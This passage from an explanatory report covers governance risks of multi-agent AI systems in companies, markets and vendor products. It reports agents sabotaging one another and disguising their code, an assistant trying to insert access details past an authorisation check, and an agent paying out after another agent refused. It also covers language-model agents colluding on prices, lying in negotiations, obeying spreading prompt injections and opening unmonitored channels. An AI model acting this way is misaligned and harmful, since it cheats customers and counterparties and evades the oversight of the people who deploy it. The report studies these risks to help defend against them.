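To fix this, software attaches three details to the question: the employee's identity, the record they are asking about and the fields they may see. It takes these details from the login session and company policy, and rejects any request that lacks them. In one retest, the assistant tried to write the details into the text of its question. The software refused all three attempts, and the assistant answered from the public directory instead. No restricted data reached an employee in 20 retests.

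This repair is less complete than the result suggests. The specialist still retrieves the whole record, and the only safeguard is an instruction to leave out fields the employee may not see. It would be safer to remove those fields before the specialist reads the record, wherever it can do its job without them. The test of whether answers remained useful was also weak, because an answer passed if it contained at least one keyword related to the task.

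Agents can also request too much on another agent's behalf. In one log the auditing agent inspected, an agent needed an access token for a single service. A helper with broader access looked up every account's password instead, and passwords for nine services ended up in the working record. A later step obtained the right token but did not remove the passwords. A permission limited to that one service would have prevented this.

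### Shared budgets, machines and code

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that showing every agent the running total isn't enough to protect a shared budget. In 33 of the 48 runs that went over the compensation cap, the agent that crossed it could already see the earlier total. Only one of those 48 agents explicitly acknowledged the cap.

The repair puts a shared ledger at the point of payment. Software adds up what the company has paid the customer that quarter, whichever agent paid it, and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap. None of the 20 retests exceeded the cap. But a new problem appeared. After the finance agent rejected a request, another agent sometimes issued the payment under its own authority. The ledger allowed this because the total stayed within the cap. A ledger that also recorded refusals could prevent it.

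Computing capacity can run out in the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. The agents wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Capping each agent's requests would be an obvious control, as it is for ordinary software.

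Conflicting instructions can also lead agents to sabotage one another. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and two departments could plausibly give such instructions by accident.

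The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, often after some sabotage. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. Better models reduce the damage, but the agents could fight this way only because each had enough access to disable the others. A deployer can remove that access and require agents to claim a piece of work in a shared record before starting it.

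Using fewer agents may work better still. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which several users share a resource, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The fixes varied by setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget, and blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders. These results fit Anthropic's advice in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) that teams start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

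### Agreement without evidence

Companies often add a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes. This fails if the second reviewer accepts what it is told without checking. Gradient Institute calls this tendency conformity bias and lists it among six main failure modes for agents that one organisation governs.

Ma and colleagues tested it with a simulated outage in a payments system. The cause was an internal update that had cut the number of available database connections from 200 to 20. A reporting agent blamed an outside vendor, and a reviewing agent could inspect the logs before it wrote the official assessment. The reviewer repeated the false claim in 20.0% of runs when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and evaluation, and in 1.7% when it came from an intern.

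The reviewers very rarely published anything they had privately judged false. Power influenced them mainly by discouraging them from checking the records. Reviewers opened none of the relevant records in 26 of 120 runs with the vice-president, compared with 3 of 120 with the intern. Across all 480 runs, reviewers blamed the vendor in 37 of the 42 runs where they opened no record, and in about two of the 438 where they opened at least one.

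Some of this reluctance came from the simulation's design. When the reporter had power, opening a restricted record counted against the reviewer's career, so the agents were partly responding to a stated penalty. A follow-up with 48 runs tested power and job title separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, though chance could explain that result (p = 0.07). An impressive title alone did not raise the error rate.

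Groups can also settle on a wrong answer when no member has power over the others. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while each agent held private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For decisions like this, collecting the evidence in one place is better than taking a vote.

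Another problem is that reviewers sharing a model independently make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. Using different models should make such coincidences rarer, but there is little evidence that it improves results. In Barrak's tests, a mixed team of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o scored 92.4% on the exam questions with structured handoffs, slightly below the 93.5% for three copies of Gemini. The mixed team was cheaper, which may be reason enough to use one. Ma and colleagues compared models in separate runs but did not test whether a mixed team would do better.

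Giving a checker independent access to the evidence has stronger support. In the repaired outage workflow, a separate checker reads the incident records without seeing the vice-president's claim, and the official report can name a cause only if the checker finds support for it in the records. All 20 retests produced complete reports, and none blamed the vendor. An earlier version of the check had blocked some well-supported reports, so deployers should also test whether this kind of control blocks things it shouldn't.

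Misplaced trust also affects which agent is chosen to do a review. In the contract workflow, the decisive clause allowed data to go abroad in breach of company policy, and only the legal agent could read that policy. The generalist's bids sounded more confident and faster. It received 57.1% of the reviews and found the problem in 35.4% of them, while the legal agent received 37.9% and found it in 84.1%. Removing the orchestrator's deadline reduced misrouting from 23 of 30 runs to 6, while a list of verified capabilities reduced it only to 16. The approver could rarely notice a poor choice of reviewer because it learned the reviewer's identity in only 9 of 240 runs.

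### How far the repairs can be trusted

The targeted failures recurred three times in 100 retests of the repaired workflows, 20 for each workflow. All three were in the discount workflow, where the repair strengthened a check before the email went out but left several competing records of the decision, so an outdated summary could still overwrite a genuine approval. Ma and colleagues conclude that every document should draw on one authoritative, versioned record. The ledger is easier to trust because it makes excessive payments impossible through the normal route instead of relying on an agent to notice them.

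The retests are weaker evidence of how much the repairs helped. All of them used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the compensation cap in only two of six runs before any repair. The same model also played the customer, judged outcomes that software could not score, and audited the repaired runs. With only 20 retests per workflow, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

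The contract retest can't show whether the repaired system would still let sound contracts through, because every contract in it contained a defect. The repair blocks a signature until there is evidence of a substantive legal review, and all 20 runs correctly ended with the contract going to a person. But a system that escalated every contract would have scored just as well.

The audit of the repaired runs also produced 30 findings beyond the targeted failures. Ma and colleagues classed 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven leads. The auditing agent looked beyond known problems, so some of these may have existed before the repairs. A workflow that passes a test for one failure may still have others, so a company should expect to repair and retest more than once.

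### A team of a thousand agents

Anthropic has used several of these remedies together at a much larger scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999. No researcher directed them, although the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

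The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in one database that they could all change at the same time. Anthropic had learned the need for a shared record from its earlier work on the same proof. In that work, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively until the team moved to a platform that recorded which pieces were still unproved.

Each agent also worked on its own virtual machine with no internet access. When agents had shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, storage or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Anthropic did not remove these controls one at a time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

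The strongest control came from the task itself. Each agent submitted its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked them again. An agent that wrongly reported a statement as proved could waste the others' time, but it could not get a false proof accepted, however many agents agreed with it. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because a program can verify its outputs, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to assess them. A company can build similar checks for parts of its work, such as matching a payment to an order or an approval to the approver's record. For a contract or a hiring decision, the closest equivalent is still a person who reads the source documents.

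## What changes when agents of different organisations meet?

The most reliable repairs inside one company depend on its authority over every agent involved. For example, the company can send all payments through one ledger or make all agents use one record. When an agent from another organisation takes part, the company has authority over only its own agents.

### What the deployer loses

The deployer can no longer inspect everything that affects the outcome. It can't read the other agent's instructions or examine its design. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and it may be impossible to combine them into one account after a failure. The deployer also may not know which model the other agent runs on. Reid and colleagues expect counterparties to use many of the same commercial models, so two companies' agents could make the same mistake without either company knowing that they use the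 same model.

The two organisations may also use the same word differently. Suppose a buyer's agent orders parts with a "deadline" of Friday. The buyer means that the parts must arrive by Friday, but the supplier's system treats it as the day the parts leave the warehouse. Both agents report success, and the parts arrive on Tuesday. A common message format doesn't prevent this, because Friday's date is a valid entry under either meaning. "Authorised" is a riskier word, since it could mean that a manager has approved a purchase or only that the buyer's account has enough credit. Reid and colleagues use both words as examples, and note that an attacker could exploit such differences.

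The deployer also can't stop the other organisation's agent, or take back a commitment that agent has already acted on. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. The negotiation lasts several days, and partway through the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. If the seller were another department, somebody could cancel the order, but here the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before committing would have prevented the mistake, and the deployer can add that check without anyone's help.

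### Agents that customers send

The number of shoppers' agents that reach retailers without a contract grew quickly in 2026. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reported that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, had recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network of merchants between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. It counts orders that an agent completed on a shopper's behalf, from finding the product to paying for it.

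These increases start from a very small base. Agents made about 0.4% of online purchases, and 0.2% by value, according to Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a commentary on Black Friday spending from a Chinese business site. The two shares are hard to reconcile with Forter's finding that the average agent order was worth $218, against $98 for direct purchases, because larger orders should give agents a bigger share of spending than of purchases. The shares are therefore best read as showing that agents still make well under 1% of purchases. Some of the more familiar figures don't measure agent purchases. For example, Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to US retail sites, but this counts people who clicked a link in an AI tool.

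How these agents check out may matter more to a deployer than how many there are. In the week of 23 November, only 20% of agent orders on Forter's network went through a commerce protocol, a standard set of messages for purchases by agents. Most of the rest went through shops' ordinary web pages. A retailer that governs agents only through the protocol would miss about four in five of those orders.

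Contact with outside agents can lead to high prices that nobody agreed to set, bad bargains, exhausted shared resources and malicious instructions that spread between companies. Researchers have found real cases of pricing software raising margins and of attackers planting instructions for agents, but the evidence on bargaining and shared resources comes mostly from simulations.

### High prices without an agreement

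Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each can see the others' prices and respond quickly. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them 10. Both charge 14 and sell 100 a day, so each makes 400. If one cuts its price to 13 and takes all the customers, it makes 600 that day, a gain of 200. But if the other matches the cut the next morning and both stay at 13, each makes 300 a day, which is 100 less than before. The first shop's gain is gone after two days at the lower price.

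The choice therefore depends on how much the shop values future profit. If it values each day's profit at a fraction *d* of the day before's, leaving the price alone is worth 400/(1 − *d*), and cutting it is worth 600 + 300*d*/(1 − *d*). Leaving it alone is worth more when *d* is above two-thirds. Software makes high prices easier to sustain because it can match a cut within minutes, which leaves the shop that cut its price almost no time to profit.

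The German petrol stations mentioned earlier provide the best evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the accepted paper in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They report that adoption raised a station's margin by roughly 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. The 28% given earlier for markets with two stations comes from a 2020 working paper.

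The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. They couldn't tell whether competing stations had bought the same product. But the stations' later behaviour fits the two-shop example. Where all competing stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, notes that researchers still dispute how large the threat is in other markets.

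*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported the first experiments with language models. Competing agents set prices over many rounds, and after each round they saw everyone's prices and their own sales. Their instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention retaliation or price wars. They could not send messages and were not told that their competitor was a machine. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

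Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, prices came close to those a monopolist would charge. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. To find out why prices rose, Fish and colleagues rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, the main results also held with GPT-5.2.

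Real competitors differ from one another more than the agents in those experiments did, and some of these differences weaken the effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such differences one at a time, mostly with agents that ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

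| Agents in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and an older learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One patient agent on a larger model and one on a smaller model | 21% |

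Using models of different sizes made almost no difference, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. A market with two or three sellers is therefore at risk even if each seller chooses its own model. Having five sellers brought prices close to the competitive level, although that result comes from one simulated market and a limited number of rounds.

How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulated a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language-model agents kept prices high when they chose a new price every round using a full history that included the rival's prices. Copies of the same agent moved towards competitive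 prices when they instead received a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds.

In mixed markets, where the two kinds of set-up met, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both could still charge more than cost. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities encourage a variety of algorithms, but on this evidence variety alone is not a dependable safeguard. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the prompt and the model will miss part of the cause.

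Nobody has yet shown language-model agents keeping prices up in a real market. Keppo and colleagues explain that deployments of such agents are too recent to have produced public data at scale. But according to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have all already adopted generative AI for pricing.

### Why a deployer may leave high prices alone

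Most failures between agents harm the deployer. But when agents keep prices high, the deployer profits at its customers' expense, as Reid and colleagues point out. An agent instructed to maximise profit will then look successful on every internal measure and trigger no alerts.

A company that dislikes the result also loses money by acting alone. If it tells its agent to undercut rivals and their agents match every cut, its profit falls along with theirs.

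The law has given companies little reason to look more closely. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, because authorities look for communication between competitors. Enforcement may become stricter. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, argued in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works.

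A deployer can read its agents' written reasoning for signs that they are avoiding price cuts to keep everyone's prices up. It can also simulate a price cut by a rival and see whether the agents retaliate, a test that Clark and Ershov suggest for competition authorities. Reid and colleagues warn against training an agent to remove the signs a monitor looks for, since the agent may then coordinate in ways that are harder to see. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4o agents developed simple signals of the kind that hidden coordination would need.

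The simplest precaution is to tell an agent explicitly not to collude. GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction in Keppo and colleagues' tests. Adding one takes little effort, but the deployer still has to check the resulting prices.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

Agents that negotiate have different information and abilities. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 10,000 for a machine and the seller would accept 7,000. Any price in between suits both. If the buyer's agent reveals its limit, the seller's agent can ask for 9,900, and the buyer's agent may accept because the price is within its limit. The buyer would then pay up to 2,900 more than it needed to, even though its spending control worked as designed.

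The gap can widen if the same agents deal with each other repeatedly. A seller's agent that keeps good records may learn when the buyer gives way, while the buyer's agent starts each negotiation from scratch. Reid and colleagues describe a stronger agent finding a flaw in a weaker one and building its strategy around that flaw.

Agents may also lie. Reid and colleagues cite simulated trading and investment in which agents bargained in bad faith. An agent might claim to have finished work that it hasn't, or exaggerate how urgently it needs a shared resource. It might also deal honestly for a long time and then cheat when the stakes are highest, which fools a counterparty that judges trustworthiness by past behaviour alone.

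The deployer's own agent could be the one that lies. Even if a company has promised to deal fairly, the agent negotiating for it may make false claims if it has been instructed to get the best price. The company then has to answer to a partner for a tactic it never chose. Including a standard of conduct in the agent's instructions should help, although Reid and colleagues caution that an agent may balance such a standard poorly against its other instructions.

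Language models seem to be poor at spotting deception. In WOLF, a benchmark that Reid and colleagues cite, agents play the party game Werewolf, where most players try to identify the hidden enemies among them. The deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even between competent people. In separate experiments on group debates, adding one persuasive adversary reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Playing a party game is different from buying goods for a business, so these figures indicate a weakness but not how much money it would cost.

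*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, presents an open-source simulated market where buyers' and sellers' agents search for each other, exchange messages, negotiate and pay. Microsoft built it to measure how much both sides gain and how far manipulation and bias distort the outcome. Other teams can add their own data, so a deployer could test a buying agent there before using it with real sellers.

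Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates for freight companies, but Reid and colleagues report that the other party is still usually a person. A person can notice an odd offer and call to ask about it. Good results from such negotiations are therefore weak evidence about what will happen when suppliers use their own agents.

### Running down a shared resource

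Agents of different companies may share a resource that none of the companies owns, such as the capacity of a power line or the water in a reservoir. Each agent has a reason to take a little more than its share. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. If one agent takes 15, only 45 remain, which double to 90. To keep the stock steady after that, each agent can take only 9 tonnes a month. All five then catch 1 tonne a month less than before, and only the agent that took too much got the extra 5 tonnes.

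If all five take 15 tonnes each, 25 tonnes remain, which double to 50. Taking the same amount the next month would require 75 tonnes, so they would empty the lake.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the test that includes the simulations of a shared lake, pasture and pollution limit described earlier. The agents in the fishery could discuss the results between harvests, but the fish stock still often collapsed.

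One possible cause is that the agents did not work out what would happen next month. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that tells each agent how much everyone can take before the stock starts to shrink. This may help an agent that has made a mistake, but it won't stop one whose principal wants more fish.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran the fishery with newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, and varied the relationships between the agents. But every group consisted of copies of one model, whereas agents from different companies would often have different models and different instructions. These models are also far behind the best available in late 2026. It is still unknown how well current agents from rival companies would share a resource.

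Competing companies are unlikely to hand their decisions to a single agent, even though this arrangement worked better in simulations by Paliskara and colleagues. Restraining one company's agents will not help much either, because other companies' agents can take what they leave. Reid and colleagues look instead to older research on shared fisheries and pastures, which can last a long time if someone monitors their use, enforces quotas and punishes repeated violations more severely.

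### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous when the affected agent talks to other agents. If the injected instruction tells the agent to repeat it, the agent includes it in its next message or summary, and the agent that receives the message may do the same. Lee and Tiwari described this in 2024 and called it prompt infection. Reid and colleagues report that later researchers have suggested that agents might reword the instruction as they pass it on, which would make it harder for a filter to recognise.

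The spread is difficult for any one company to see, because each might notice only a strange request or an unexpected call to an outside service. The company where the problem started may have no business relationship with the company it harms.

Such attempts also happen outside the laboratory, for example on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. More than two million agents had registered by the time of *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). A risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, cited by Reid and colleagues, found 506 injection attempts on the site in 72 hours. One participant made 60 identical posts. Another security report found that anyone could edit an existing post without logging in, so an agent could read something harmful in a post that its owner had already checked.

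Moltbook had other problems besides injection. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity there and examined two spam campaigns in detail.

The 506 attempts show that people, or agents working for them, are already writing instructions for other people's agents. They don't show how many agents obeyed, or whether any of the instructions reached a company. Most company agents also have no reason to read Moltbook. Companies are probably more exposed through agents that read the open web for ordinary purposes, such as summarising customers' opinions.

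The evidence of harm is firmer for add-ons that people download to give agents new skills. Reid and colleagues report confirmed incidents in which the documentation for such an add-on contained hidden instructions. In a demonstration, security researchers at Zenity Labs showed that an injected instruction could make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker's bot. An agent can leave the channels its owner monitors in this way.

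A deployer can do a lot about this by itself. It can remove hidden text from web pages and have one agent, with no permission to act, rewrite untrusted material before any other agent sees it. If an injected instruction takes over that agent, it can't send money or open files. It can still write a misleading summary, so the agents that act on it also need narrow permissions.

### Who can apply the remedies

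Reid and colleagues group their remedies by who can apply them: the deployer alone, organisations that have agreed on common rules, or the operator of the shared platform.

| Problem | The deployer alone | The parties by agreement | The platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different meanings | Restate the terms before committing | Define terms such as "deadline" and decide how to settle disputes | Enforce common message formats |
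| High prices | Review its agents' reasoning and limit the price data they receive | Require every seller to monitor its agents and share the results | Look for matching price moves and suspend the agents involved |
| Bad bargains | Have a person approve large deals | Set standards of conduct and cancellation periods | Verify identities and keep records of past conduct |
| Exhausted resources | Cap its own agents' use | Set limits that bind everyone | Ration use and slow all agents when the total gets too high |
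| Spreading instructions | Filter what agents read and narrow their permissions | Test defences together and report incidents to one another | Restrict agents to monitored channels and label data with its origin |

**Agreements** suit organisations that already know each other. A company and its main supplier can define "authorised" in their contract and have both agents send back a summary of the terms before either commits. They can also test their agents together and agree on a cooling-off period, although the latter slows every deal to protect against a few bad ones. These measures don't cover an anonymous shopper's agent. Agreements are also a poor remedy for high prices if only the sellers take part, because the customers who would benefit from lower prices have no say.

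Platforms can see activity across companies, which no seller can do alone. A marketplace could notice that five sellers' prices rise together every Monday, even if each seller's logs look normal. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale can also earn more when prices are high, so it may not be eager to act. Competition authorities therefore need some way to examine the same data.

Most other platform remedies depend on identity. A record of past conduct is useless if an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and one operator could register many agents that praise one another. Operators could evade a per-agent quota in the same ways. Identity checks therefore have to connect every agent to a person or organisation that the platform has verified. Reid and colleagues warn that vendors may adopt incompatible identity standards, so an agent that one platform can verify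 may be unverifiable on another.

Agents can still say false things under their real names. Some cryptographic methods let an agent prove one fact without revealing the details behind it. For example, a buyer could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its balance. This would help with the bargaining problem, because a seller could trust the buyer's ability to pay without learning its limit. The proof wouldn't show whether the buyer will be honest about anything else.

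**Circuit breakers** for a whole market address instability that agents can cause without deception or greed. Suppose thousands of shoppers' agents watch the price of electricity and all switch to the cheapest supplier on the same day. The supplier can't meet the demand and raises its price, so the agents all switch to the next one. Each agent has served its user sensibly, but together they have made the market unstable. The risk grows when many shoppers use the same product. Huxiu reports that Meta's Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the latest week, so one update to Muse could change the behaviour behind about half of those orders at once.

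A platform can respond by delaying transactions slightly, or by pausing them when too many agents do the same thing. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Stock exchanges publish theirs, which lets traders prepare for a halt. Secrecy seems reasonable against agents that probe for limits, but a platform should at least tell deployers what will happen to their unfinished orders when it pauses the market.

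On the open web, there is often no platform to do any of this. A deployer can refuse to deal with agents it can't identify, which turns away some customers, or it can serve them through an agent with very limited powers, such as one that answers product questions but can't grant refunds. About four in five agent orders still arrive outside the commerce protocols, so retailers can't yet leave this choice to the platforms.

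## What risks come with an agent bought from a vendor?

A deployer gives a vendor's agent access and permissions inside its own systems, whereas it can refuse to deal with a stranger's agent. Reid and colleagues treat governing the vendor's agent as the deployer's job, even though the vendor controls much of how the agent works.

Buying an agent from a vendor creates five risks. The buyer can't fully inspect the agent, and the vendor can change it after the buyer has approved it. The agent may inherit permissions granted to an older product. Attackers can reach the buyer through the vendor or a component the agent uses. Many buyers may also depend on the same model and lose access to it at the same time.

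### What vendors disclose

To predict how an agent will behave, a buyer would want to see its model, written instructions, tools and test results, but vendors publish little of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what was public about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Thirteen were enterprise platforms for automating business tasks, twelve were chat applications with tools, and five operated a browser or device. The index covers only general-purpose products that customers could use without software engineers, so it leaves out specialised products such as legal agents.

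The team collected 45 items of information about each of the 30 agents from public material and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents. Eight of the items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across all the agents. The team found no public information for 135 of those entries.

| What the developer had not documented publicly | Agents out of 30 |
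| --- | --- |
| Results of its own safety tests | 25 |
| Whether any third party had tested the agent | 23 |
| Usage monitoring, beyond notices about usage limits | 12 |
| An AI safety framework | 10 |
| Guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| Compliance with a standard such as SOC 2 | 5 |
| A way to stop the agent | 4 |

The gaps were largest in the products companies are most likely to buy. Safety information was missing for 66% of the entries on enterprise platforms, compared with 44% for chat applications. Enterprise vendors tend to define safety as compliance and data security. A data-security certificate is useful, but it doesn't show how often an agent will send a customer the wrong answer. HubSpot lists several certifications for its Breeze agents and names the firm that tested the product by trying to break into it, but doesn't publish the firm's methods or results.

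Tests of the underlying model can't fill this gap, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also sell the underlying model. A buyer of an agent from a smaller vendor may therefore find a long safety report on the model but no safety evaluation of the agent.

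These counts cover only what developers have published. A vendor may have test results that it shows only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so some gaps may be mistakes that nobody fixed. The buyer should still ask for the missing results before assuming they exist.

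Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a platform such as HubSpot's as a joint product, in which the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Each may assume that the other has tested the part in between. For instance, many platforms offer guardrails as optional modules that the customer has to switch on.

### Changes after approval

An approval applies to the version of the agent that was tested. The vendor can later replace the model, rewrite the instructions, add a tool or change a filter, often without any action by the buyer. HubSpot's platform, for example, automatically selects a model from OpenAI's range, so a customer may not know which model handled a particular task.

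Average scores can hide the effect of a vendor's change to an agent. Suppose a refund agent handles 98 of 100 test cases correctly, and its two mistakes involve refunds of about $10. The vendor then switches to a new model, which also gets 98 right, but its two mistakes involve refunds of $5,000. The score is the same, but the possible loss is about 500 times as large. A buyer can notice this only if it keeps the individual results and runs the same cases again after the change.

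Anthropic's Fable 5 is an example of a model that changed while keeping its name. Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026 and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a request is blocked, the system shows the user a notice and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A coding agent built on Fable 5 might therefore do some steps of a job with Fable 5 and others with Opus 4.8, and if it runs overnight, there may be nobody to read the notice.

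The terms of service can change too. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as a change of policy. A company that had promised its own clients faster deletion would have had to notice this before moving an agent to the new model. Billing also changed, and after 7 July accounts that had not activated usage credits could not run Fable 5 (McCann, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). A person waiting for an agent's output could mistake this billing problem for a technical fault.

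Updates also repair weaknesses, so refusing all changes isn't a good answer. In more than 99% of cases, the new classifier blocks the technique that led to the withdrawal. A buyer able to freeze the old version would have kept its flaw. The buyer needs notice of a change and enough time to repeat its tests, and it can try to get both in the contract.

A bigger change occurs when a vendor adds an agent to software that the buyer approved for something else. ChatGPT and Perplexity both launched in 2022 and gained agent features later. A company that approved ChatGPT in 2023 as a tool for drafting text might have assessed the risk of a bad paragraph. The same interface can now answer a question or carry out a task on a website, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. An approval recorded under the product's name won't show that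 the product has gained these abilities.

### Permissions inherited from an older product

An agent added to existing software may use permissions the software already has. Suppose a company gave an email program access to every message in an employee's mailbox so that the employee could search it. The search feature only displays messages. If the vendor adds an agent that can also write and send email, a hidden instruction in an incoming message might lead the agent to forward confidential messages. The program can read the same messages as before, but that access is now much riskier.

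Agents also expose old mistakes in file permissions. A salary spreadsheet may have been open to all staff for years without anyone noticing, because nobody knew where to look. An agent that searches every file its user can open may find the spreadsheet in seconds and quote from it, even though no permissions have changed.

Joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026 illustrates this problem with a hypothetical company. The company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The company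 is slow to notice because the logged actions look like a trusted agent's normal work.

The agencies' support-system scenario, mentioned earlier, shows why the timing of permission checks matters. The system checks its scheduling component's permissions only once, at start-up, and then reuses the result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore use account functions that should require a new check for every request. Because the company has not separated its agents from one another, the attacker can also reach the billing and refund agents.

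To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise checking authorisation at every request and replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job ends. They also advise limiting each agent to the access its task requires. For example, a calendar agent should see only the meetings of the person who asked.

A deployer can treat an embedded agent like a new member of staff who starts with no access. Some products don't allow this because the agent shares its user's account. The deployer can then only reduce the user's own access, switch the feature off or accept the risk. All of these options require knowing that the agent is there, so the inventory needs to include embedded agents.

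### The theft through Drift

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies through Drift, a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, without having to deceive it. Drift powers AI chatbots on company websites, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own customers. The connection used access tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a password.

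Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's summary of Salesloft's account. They used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems, mostly between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost sensitive data.

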